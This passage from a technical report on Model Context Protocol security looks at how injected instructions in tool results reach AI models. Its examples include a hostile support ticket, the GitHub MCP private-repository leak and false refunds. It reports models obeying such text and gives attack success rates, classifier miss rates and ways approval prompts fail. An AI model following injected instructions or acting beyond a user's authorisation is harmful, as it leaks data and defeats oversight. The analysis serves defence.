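Only a comparison with another source can expose a false or incomplete list. Ana could open the ticket service in her browser and count the new tickets. A second tool server that read the same database would be less useful, because it would repeat the same errors. Checking every result this way would take Ana longer than reading the tickets herself, so a check makes most sense before a costly step such as issuing a refund.

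The model can introduce errors too, by reporting results from a tool it never called. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) addresses this by having the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, create a receipt for each call. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, a timestamp and an HMAC. The model doesn't have the HMAC key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The receipt can also record how many results came back, but the HMAC covers that number only indirectly, through the hash of the output, so anyone relying on the number should recount the results.

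These receipts record what the runtime received, so a false ticket list also gets a valid receipt. The software in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) separates recording a tool's output from marking it as trusted. Its receipts contain a signed hash of each output, but it provides no way to sign untrusted tool text or the model's own prose as trusted statements.

### The NSA's advice and the current specification

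In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) notes that the protocol relies on TLS and "is unaware of message integrity". The NSA recommends that each message carry a signature, an expiry time and data that lets the receiver detect replays. The signature should tie each request to its time and context.

The NSA also advises organisations to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component. It recommends checking the output's length, scanning for forbidden keywords, applying the organisation's own policies and looking for injected instructions. These checks are still necessary after an organisation adopts signatures, because a vetted server can sign a harmful reply.

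The July 2026 specification came two months later and asks for less.

| Matter | NSA advice | MCP tools specification |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Sign and verify messages | No signature field |
| Replay | Add expiry times and replay protection | No rule for tool results |
| Content of results | Treat as untrusted and filter at each step | Servers must sanitise; clients should validate |
| Records | Log calls, identities and, where feasible, hashes of results | Clients should log tool use |

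The specification's only mandatory duty is for the server to sanitise its output, which a hostile server will ignore. The client's checks would protect Ana from such a server, but the specification only recommends them, so a client can pass every result straight to the model and still comply.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol does require integrity protection in the opposite direction, for state that the client holds during a task and returns to the server, if that state affects access or business decisions. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes how the official Python kit seals the state when it leaves the server and verifies it on return. This lets the server detect a client that alters the state, but Ana's client has no standard way to detect a gateway that alters the tickets.

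Developers who want that protection have to add it themselves. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports that many do, using signatures or authentication codes, and examines how developers misuse them. With a common format, developers would not each have to design their own, and a client could check signatures from servers it had never dealt with.

### Tests with hostile servers

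Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when the tool server is the attacker. They built a hostile server for each of twelve kinds of attack and ran most of them against combinations of three hosts and five models. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and an application built with the fast-agent framework. They ran 15 trials for each combination, each in a new conversation.

The attack through tool results succeeded in every trial, across ten combinations of host and model. The hosts put the server's text into the model's context without filtering it, and all the models passed the malicious content on to the user.

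Attacks through resource content succeeded less often, in 67.8% of trials on average, and the rate varied widely by host. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 100% in Claude Desktop and 13.3% in fast-agent. Claude Desktop passes a resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it into the user's input. Further tests confirmed that the way a host passes the resource affects how the model interprets instructions in the text.

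The 100% figure comes from a single hostile server for that kind of attack and models released by mid-2025. It is good evidence that those hosts had no filter on tool results, but weak evidence about how current models respond. A better model may refuse to pass on an obvious scam, but it has far fewer signs that something is wrong when the false result is a plausible ticket.

Scanning servers before installation caught few of the attacks made through tool results. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 hostile servers, ten for each kind of attack, and ran two scanners on them. Of the ten that attacked through tool results, mcp-scan detected none and AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code, detected two. Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Zhao and colleagues also describe an investment tool that gives accurate advice at first and later urges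 the user to buy a particular stock. A short trial before approval could easily miss that change.

### Attested messages and what they cost

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension that gives each server a certificate listing what it may do and adds an HMAC to every message. It also labels requests that come from a server and prompts the user before data moves between servers.

Maloyan and Namiot tested the MCP extension on 847 attack scenarios with four ordinary tool servers and one hostile one. They used three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of scenarios under plain MCP and 12.4% with the extension. For manipulated tool results, the rate fell from 52.1% to 14.2%.

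Maloyan and Namiot didn't report results for each measure separately, so the contribution of message authentication is unknown. It was probably small for manipulated results, because a hostile server with valid credentials can authenticate its own false reply. They list this among the attacks that AttestMCP doesn't stop. They attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions inside content that servers retrieved legitimately.

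The results for attacks that spread between servers are also hard to interpret. In one comparison, these attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time when the user had to approve each data transfer, and 8.7% when the software blocked all transfers. AttestMCP requires user approval by default, yet its final success rate for these attacks is also 8.7%. Its other measures might explain why the rate isn't closer to 31.7%, but the paper doesn't say. The tests also assumed that users read every approval request carefully, and didn't include attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP itself.

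Signing adds too little delay to be a serious obstacle. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which combines signatures with policy checks, measured about 0.1 ms to create a signature on ordinary hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) measured 0.62 ms for a full set of checks on an MCP call that would typically take 50 to 500 ms without them. Writing the log entry took almost three quarters of the 0.62 ms.

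| Work | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Create a signature | 0.10 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Verify a signature | 0.09 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Check certificates and a token, then write a log entry | 0.62 ms | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |
| Process a message under AttestMCP | 2.4 ms, or 8.3 ms if the certificate is new to the client | Maloyan and Namiot |
| Protect a model's reply with a provider signature | 2.97 ms | *Rewriting the Response Path* |
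| Have a language model check a message's content | 150–500 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Create a zero-knowledge proof about 4,096 characters of text | 750 ms | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |

The measurements come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so small differences between them mean little. Cryptographic checks take a few milliseconds at most, far less than checks on meaning, which can take as long as the tool call itself. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, are also slow to create, although the one in the table takes only 1.28 ms to verify.

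Managing the keys is harder. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains issue certificates for servers in their own ecosystems and recognise each other's. A commercial operator would prove control of a domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of a package account. In an emergency, such as a compromised package account, the issuer would withdraw the certificate within four hours.

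Clients would also need a policy for servers that have no certificate. AttestMCP can accept them with a warning, ask the user each time or refuse them. If most servers still have no certificate, users will probably choose the warning, and an attacker can then offer a server without one. However, once a server has presented valid credentials, the client warns the user if those credentials later disappear.

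### Replies that attack the client program

A reply can harm the client software before the model reads anything. In July 2025 the software security company JFrog (2025) announced such a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote. This program lets applications that can connect only to local tool servers use remote ones. At the time, these applications included Claude Desktop and Cursor.

During login, the client receives the address of a login page from the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) traces a flaw in mcp-remote to crafted input in that address, which could make the user's computer run an attacker's commands. JFrog reported a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could gain full control of the machine. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 had the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed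 no known exploitation on the day of the announcement.

The attack comes before the user has logged in, so a token's audience and scope can't prevent it. A signature wouldn't have helped either, because a hostile server can sign a dangerous address. JFrog advised users to upgrade, avoid untrusted servers and always use HTTPS. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* notes that a local attacker who intercepted the connection could also exploit the flaw, and HTTPS does block that version of the attack. But the only protection against a hostile server is client software that handles every value from the server as data and never lets it become part of a command.

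The July specification applies this principle in at least one place. A server can ask the client to copy certain tool inputs into HTTP headers, and the client must reject the tool if the header name contains control characters such as line breaks. Developers still have to handle other risks. Zhao and colleagues list oversized replies that overload the client, and images or other files built to exploit a weakness in the software that opens them. The specification recommends time limits on tool calls, and the NSA's checks on length would catch oversized replies.

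### Requests for input and displayed interfaces

A tool server can also respond to a call by asking the user for input, as when Ana has to log in to the ticket service. Akamai says the revision eliminates unsolicited prompts from servers.

The request can include a short form. The client must show which server sent the request, let Ana review and change her answers, and give her clear ways to decline or cancel. The server can provide default answers, which the client should fill in, so Ana could easily submit values she never chose.

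Zhao and colleagues describe a restaurant-booking tool that shows a "free meal" lottery and asks for a government ID number. The ban on asking for secrets in a form covers only credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. Servers may still ask for details such as names and email addresses. An ID number doesn't clearly belong to either group. A client that enforced the ban exactly as written might therefore display the lottery form, and Ana would have to recognise the trick herself.

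When the server sends a web address instead, the Model Context Protocol requires the client to show Ana the full address. The client should also highlight the domain and warn her about suspicious addresses, such as those with lookalike letters from other alphabets. These rules let Ana see where she is going, but she still has to judge whether the site's owner is honest.

An older feature called sampling lets a server prompt the user's model to generate text. Maloyan and Namiot found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue did not show users which prompts came from a server. Attacks through sampling succeeded in 67.2% of their tests. The July revision deprecated the feature but did not remove it.

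Servers can also show small interactive pages inside the conversation through an extension called MCP Apps, which Model Context Protocol (2025) proposed in November 2025. A ticket server could show Ana a sortable table with a button to close each ticket. The page runs in a sandbox, a restricted frame that Model Context Protocol describes as strongly isolated from the host application. According to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*, the page must declare every outside domain it contacts, and the browser enforces the list. The host can review the page's template in advance, log the page's messages and require Ana's approval before a button triggers a tool call.

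These measures protect the host application from the page, but the server still decides what the page displays. A declared domain may belong to the attacker, and the server can later fill a reviewed template with false tickets. Akamai warns of phishing through AI interfaces that users already trust. A fake login box inside Ana's assistant could be more believable than the same box on an unfamiliar website, because she uses the assistant every day.

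## Why identity checks do not stop injected instructions

Anyone can open a ticket with Ana's company through a form on its website. Suppose an outsider fills in the form under his real name and adds injected instructions for any AI system that reads the ticket. He wants it to look up another customer's contact details and include them in its reply to him. He hasn't stolen a password or a token, and he has no access to the tool server.

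Ana now uses her assistant for routine replies as well as summaries, so her grant covers reading tickets, looking up customers and replying to them. She asks for a summary of the new tickets. The tool server returns the outsider's ticket with the rest, and the model follows the instructions in it.

### A hostile ticket that passes every check

The assistant makes three calls that morning to fetch the tickets, look up the other customer and send the reply. Suppose the company uses pinned definitions, token exchange and signed results, and all of them work.

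| Check | What it confirms | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Server's certificate and pinned definitions | The client has reached the approved domain, and the tool definitions are the ones Ana approved | The server is honest and hasn't changed |
| Login, consent and PKCE | Ana approved this client, and the client that started the login finished it | Both happened weeks ago |
| Token check when fetching tickets | A trusted authorisation server issued this token for this tool server, with enough scope | Ana's grant covers reading tickets |
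| Token exchange | The tool server is acting for Ana | It is |
| Ticket service's certificate | The tool server has reached the right domain | It has |
| Signature, timestamp and schema of the result | The list is recent, unaltered and well formed | The customer's message is a free-text field |
| Token check when looking up the customer | The same as for fetching tickets | Ana's grant covers customer records |
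| Ticket service's own permissions | Ana may see this customer's record | Support staff need such records every day |
| Token check when sending the reply | The same as for fetching tickets | Ana's grant covers replies |

The tool server applies one rule to all three calls. If *τ* is the token and *c* is the call, it accepts the call when

valid(*τ*) ∧ aud(*τ*) = this server ∧ required(*c*) ⊆ scope(*τ*)

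Here aud(*τ*) is the token's audience and required(*c*) is the set of scopes the call needs. The rule has no term for the text that led the model to choose *c*. If Ana had asked for the same customer's details herself, her client would have sent an identical call. The server could require a reason with each call, but the model would write that reason after reading the outsider's ticket.

The logs would also accurately show that the tool server looked up a customer and sent a reply on Ana's behalf. To find the cause, an investigator would need the text of the ticket and the order of the calls. The NSA warns that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details.

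### The sender of a message and the author of its words

Authentication establishes who sent a message. The outsider's words pass from the ticket service to the tool server, then to Ana's client, and then to the model. Each receiver can verify its immediate sender, and each of those senders is honest. The harm comes from the outsider, who wrote the words but sent nothing directly to Ana's client.

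The company could also try to authenticate whoever writes a ticket, by having the ticket service make every customer log in and attach a verified name to each ticket. The name would help an investigator and might discourage some attackers, although the outsider in this example gave his real name anyway. It wouldn't settle whether the assistant should do what the ticket says. Ana's job is to read messages from people she has no reason to trust, and an intruder may have taken over the account of a customer she does trust.

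Embrace The Red's *MCP*, an article on a security researcher's blog, treats injected instructions and the confused deputy as related threats that affect every way of giving a model tools. Ana's assistant is a confused deputy, but the usual remedy of checking the permissions of whoever supplied the input works poorly here. In Hardy's example, the compiler could have checked whether the user who supplied the file name was allowed to write to that file. Ana's tool server can't check the outsider's permissions in the same way, because the call arrives in Ana's name and contains nothing the server could recognise as his.

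### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Programmers solved a similar problem in other software long ago. When a web shop searches its database for a name that a customer typed, a well-written program sends the database a command with a blank in it. The database fixes the structure of the command before filling the blank, so nothing the customer typed can become part of the command.

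A language model has no such step. The host joins its own standing instructions *s*, Ana's request *u* and the tool result *r* into one sequence of text. The model then produces its output *y* according to a probability that depends on all of them:

*p*(*y* | *s*, *u*, *r*)

Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritise instructions from the host and the user over any in a tool result, an order called an instruction hierarchy. This training helps a great deal, but it makes the model tend to follow that order and does not guarantee that it will. The same network interprets both Ana's request and the ticket, and no separate component stops the ticket's words from affecting which tool the model calls next. The model couldn't summarise the ticket if those words had no effect on its output.

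Better markers wouldn't fully solve this, because whether a sentence is data or an instruction depends partly on what the user wants. Suppose a customer writes, "Please send my invoices to my new address." Ana's assistant should report the request if she asked for a summary, but change the address if she asked it to deal with routine requests. A filter that removed every instruction from the tickets would also remove the requests that most customers wrote to make.

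Ana's requests are usually short and leave out details, so the model has to infer which actions she would want. An attacker can phrase his instructions to look like requests for those actions. Human support staff face the same difficulty, and fraudsters sometimes trick them, but staff can ask a colleague, and one trick rarely works on all of them at once. By contrast, text that misleads one copy of a model may well mislead every other copy.

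Embrace The Red concludes that injection has no deterministic solution, meaning none that works every time by design, and recommends keeping a person in control of what the agent does. More recent measurements show much lower rates of successful injection, but they do not contradict that conclusion.

### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) reported a case of this kind involving the official tool server of GitHub, a platform where many developers keep their code. Projects on GitHub are called repositories and can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue.

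The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and put injected instructions in an issue on the public repository. They connected the Claude Desktop application to GitHub's server and asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

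The researchers demonstrated this on their own account. It closely matches Ana's case because the server was genuine, the credentials were valid and the issue was exactly as its author had written it. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the researchers didn't exploit a bug in the server. The agent could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's account, and one grant covered everything in that account.

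The NSA lists the case among its examples of real MCP security problems. It correctly blames the broad grant, which let tools read private repositories and write to public ones, but it describes those tools as malicious or compromised. Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works with fully trusted tools. This matters to a company deciding what to fix, because a review of the server's code would have found nothing wrong and reinstalling it from a trusted source wouldn't have helped.

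By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking each action, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead. A user who had done so would have seen no prompt before the private data became public.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with changes to its server alone. Invariant Labs sells security software for agents and recommended its own products in the same article, so it had an interest in making this argument. The argument is still sound, because the server couldn't detect what had prompted the model to request a file.

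In August 2025, GitHub's remote server began to block secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub (2025) said this helps against injected instructions that trick an agent into pasting credentials into a call. The check covers both what the agent reads and what it writes, and is free on every plan.

Scanning for access tokens helps prevent a serious kind of leak, since a stolen token can open many other systems. It would probably not have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a scanner can recognise many tokens by their format, while a salary or a plan to move abroad is ordinary text with no distinctive format.

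Other products have had similar flaws. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let injected instructions extract data without any action by the user, as Cross notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Invariant Labs mentions another in GitLab Duo, an assistant for software developers.

### How often injected instructions succeed now

Claude 4 Opus is now an old model. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues tested a hostile server, and none of the models they tried blocked its content. The best models of 2026 do far better on comparable tests.

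The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. They are based on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to mislead agents with injected instructions. It chose 1,804 attacks from the entries that had worked across several models and grouped them into 37 scenarios. Each attack is meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or sending money.

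The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, though they had Anthropic's ordinary classifiers, which pass some requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs but hardly affected the result, because attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with the older model and 4 of 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1 itself.

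Most of the successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate for Fable 5.1 reached 4.1% after 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to Ana's tickets.

Models from other labs did much worse. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, and the success rate for most was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Ana's risk therefore depends heavily on which model her assistant uses, and the host application may select it without notifying her.

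Gray Swan ran the tests, so the results aren't simply Anthropic's assessment of its own model, but they probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attacks are a fixed set that people wrote for other models. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse on attacks from competitions in which they were targets, so it leaves such models out of the comparison. Someone who tailored an attack to Fable 5.1 could expect a success rate above 1.0%. The tool-use figure also covers only some of the 37 scenarios.

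Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also runs adaptive tests, in which the attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the model responded. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card of June 2026, reports that such attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. These tests are harsher than most real attacks in one way, because the attacker practises on the exact scenario. A real attacker can't see Ana's set-up, and repeated failures might give him away.

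Fable 5 gave way to only 0.6% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but an outside test showed that a carefully tailored attack could still lead it to run untrusted code without asking. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) reports ten runs in which the user asked only for a summary of a simple code repository, a request as harmless as Ana's. The attack came from text in the tool results. In two runs the model looked more closely and refused, and four runs set off the safety classifiers. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had fallen for the attack more reliably. Ten runs of one attack can't establish a general rate.

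OpenAI's system card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the company's own prompt injection results among its robustness tests. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, the kind that arrives in outside content such as a ticket. The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, hundreds of times higher for indirect attacks. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, but the gap is what one would expect if models find it easier to rank instructions by speaker than to notice instructions inside material they have to read.

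The 97.13% figure alone doesn't show how many attempts an attacker had or which safeguards were on, so comparing it with Gray Swan's figures is not a reliable way to rank the two companies' models. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

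If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 17.8%, the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% after about 36 attempts. The measured rate of 78.6% is much lower, so the attempts weren't independent, and in some scenarios every attempt must have failed. The formula fits Fable 5.1 better. Attacks on it succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, so *p* ≈ 0.07%, and the formula gives 1.0% after 15 attempts, the same as the measured rate.

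A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand companies' assistants each read one hostile ticket and *p* is 0.07%, the formula gives about a 50% chance that at least one assistant obeys. At Opus 5's rate of 0.4%, the chance is about 98%. These figures assume that the benchmark's rates carry over to real tickets and that the companies' results are independent. The second assumption is doubtful when many companies use the same model.

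Ana's odds look good if her assistant runs one of the most robust models, and Anthropic's products add further protections that these rates don't include. But a tool server that correctly checks a token's audience rejects every token meant for another service, however many times the attacker tries, and no lab has reported a defence against injected instructions that is as reliable.

### What narrower permissions prevent

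A security engineer might reply that the real mistake was the broad access Ana granted her assistant. If it could only read tickets, the model might still follow the outsider's instructions to look up a customer and send a reply, but the tool server would reject both calls with a 403 error.

This is a strong reply. In the GitHub case, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the theft by keeping the private ones out of reach. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes the case as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Data theft needs all three, so restricting permissions to remove any one of them prevents it. Ana's assistant can't avoid hostile text if its job is to read tickets, so its permissions would have to remove one of the other two.

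How much a narrower grant achieves depends on what she wants done:

| What the assistant may do | What the outsider can no longer get | What he may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Replies, refunds and customer records | A false or incomplete summary |
| Read and answer one customer's tickets at a time | Other customers' data | A wrong promise, or internal notes about his own case |
| Read all tickets and customer records, and reply | Refunds and deletions | Other customers' data in a reply |
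| Read tickets, reply and issue refunds | Deletions and other customers' full records | A refund he isn't owed |

Even in the narrowest case, the outsider can influence what Ana reads. His instructions might lead the model to leave out someone else's complaint or to describe his own as urgent. The model can do this without another tool call, so no permission applies. Ana would have to open the tickets herself to notice.

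Limiting the assistant to one customer at a time is probably the most useful restriction for routine replies, because an outsider who misleads it can then reach little beyond his own case. Invariant Labs proposed a similar rule for GitHub that limits an agent to one repository per session. It said the rule maintains full functionality "within authorized boundaries", but this is true only of tasks that need a single repository. Ana's original request involves more than one customer's file, because the assistant has to read many customers' messages together to summarise the new tickets or find out whether ten people have reported the same fault.

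Narrow grants also take more time to use, so people choose broad ones. Invariant Labs notes that token permissions are often rigid and limit what an agent can do. A developer who works on several repositories might need a separate token for each, and would have to switch tokens or stop whenever the agent needed access that the current one didn't allow.

MCP's authorisation rules ease this by letting the client request a missing scope when a call fails. But an injected instruction could trigger such a request and bring up a consent page while Ana was doing an ordinary task. The page would come from the real authorisation server, name her real assistant and list a permission that support staff commonly use. It would not show that a ticket had prompted the request. If she approved, the narrow grant would no longer block the attack.

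Some of the risk would remain even with perfectly chosen permissions. Let *G* be the set of calls that Ana's grant allows, *N* the calls her task may need and *H* the calls that an attacker could use to do harm. The attacker can use the calls in

*G* ∩ *H*

Narrowing the grant removes calls from *G*. If it removes any call in *N*, the task may fail, so the narrowest useful grant is *G* = *N*, and this leaves

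*N* ∩ *H*

That set contains little more than the calls that fetch tickets when the task is to summarise them with read access, but for a task such as handling refunds, it contains the calls that Ana wants the assistant to make.

Suppose Ana lets the assistant refund up to €50 when a parcel hasn't arrived. The limit is sensible and caps the loss on each ticket, but an outsider whose parcel did arrive can still write a ticket that leads the model to skip the delivery check and pay him. He doesn't need anyone's private data, so Willison's three conditions don't apply. A tighter scope can't separate his refund from a genuine one, because both are for similar amounts and use the same tool and token. The assistant needs permission to pay customers who are owed money, and Ana's token contains no information about which customers those are.

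## Limiting what an agent does after reading untrusted content

Ana's token is the same whether the assistant refunds a customer who is owed money or one who lied about a parcel, so a defence has to use something besides the caller's identity to distinguish the two calls. It can examine the text the model read, ask Ana, apply rules to the call's arguments, or track where the data came from.

These defences differ in how they handle the outsider's two hostile tickets. In the theft ticket, he asks for another customer's contact details. In the refund ticket, he falsely claims that his parcel never arrived and adds text meant to make the model skip the delivery check.

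### Filtering tool results

A filter checks each tool result before the model reads it. The filter may search for suspicious phrases or use a second model trained to recognise injected instructions. When it flags a result, the software can delete the suspicious passage, withhold the whole result or pass it on with a warning.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that scans files, web pages and replies from outside tools. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning for the model to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. Ana would lose no tickets with this kind of filter, but her model would still read the outsider's instructions. Deleting flagged tickets would keep those instructions away from the model, but it would also remove some honest tickets, such as one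 from a customer who pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is real.

Filters generally do worse against attackers who adapt their wording than against the attacks their developers tested. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) therefore warns that developers have to keep retuning them.

A filter's benefit is also hard to measure when the model already resists most attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models protected by the probe and a check on each action. Only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded without those protections, so the protections could stop very few additional attacks.

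Better detection wouldn't solve the refund case. If the outsider leaves out the injected text and just writes that his parcel never came, his ticket is identical to an honest customer's.

### Asking the user

The host can pause before a call, show Ana the tool's name and arguments, and let her decide. A tool server can also ask for confirmation partway through a call, just as it asks for other input. The database company Supabase, quoted by Model Context Protocol, wants to ask for confirmation this way before running a query that would delete data.

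With the theft ticket, Ana's best chance to catch the theft is just before the reply goes out, when the outsider's name and another customer's phone number appear in the same message. She would learn little from the earlier prompt for the lookup, because she looks up customers all day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it.

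Even a prompt with the right information helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command.

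The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real project might be more careful. The lack of risk is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

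Reports from real use also show problems with approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both.

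Showing users fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them read more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. They received fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than participants using the other designs, but approved more of those actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under their rules.

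*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In this model, referring more actions to the reviewer can make a system less safe. The result comes from a simulation rather than a study of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

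Many products let users choose "always allow" to avoid repeated prompts, but that approval can remain in force after the tool's behaviour changes. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval. It cites a demonstration with the messaging service WhatsApp, in which a hostile server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

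Asking users to approve plans may work better than asking them to approve single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. However, the assistant writes its plan before it reads the tickets, so Ana could approve a sensible plan that the outsider's text later changes.

### Checking each call against a policy

OAuth scopes can't determine whether the assistant should pay this refund, because Ana grants them before anyone knows which refunds will be requested. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* explains that scopes suit broad requests, such as reading a profile, but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to one named merchant. The standard adds a structured field for such details. But if Ana had to approve a new token for every refund, she would again be answering a prompt for each one.

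A policy check makes the decision when the call arrives. It allows a call only if

*P*(*u*, *f*, *a*, *e*) = true

where *u* is the user, *f* is the tool, *a* is its arguments and *e* stands for facts from other systems. For refunds, Ana's company could require all of the following:

- The amount is €50 or less.
- The order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.
- The carrier has no record of delivery.
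- Nobody has already refunded the order.

Ordinary code checks these conditions, so the outsider can't persuade the model to skip the delivery check. The rule blocks his refund if the carrier recorded the delivery correctly. It also blocks a refund for an honest customer whose parcel the courier left at the wrong door and marked as delivered.

*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, by the head of the access-control company Permit.io, recommends putting such rules in a separate service. A gateway checks the token, sends the details of the call to this service and forwards the call only if the service allows it. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* places the check inside the tool server, just before the tool runs, where the code can determine whether the user may access a particular record. Both companies sell software for these checks.

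The same kind of rule does less to stop the theft ticket. Ana is allowed to read the other customer's record and to answer the outsider, so the lookup and the reply both pass, even though combining them causes harm. A rule could block the combination by tracking whose records the assistant has already opened, but checking each call separately doesn't do this.

Writing a rule for every tool takes work, and some companies use a model to judge calls instead. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results and the agent's explanations, so the classifier doesn't read the text of a hostile ticket or a misled agent's reasons for making a call. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags.

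Anthropic tested this classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The sample of 52 is too small to give a precise rate.

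If Ana asked only for a summary, a classifier like this would probably block the lookup and reply that the outsider wanted, since neither helps with her request. But if she asked the assistant to answer the new tickets, both calls would look ordinary. The classifier couldn't check whose details belonged in the reply, because it never receives the tickets.

### What a gateway can decide from the headers

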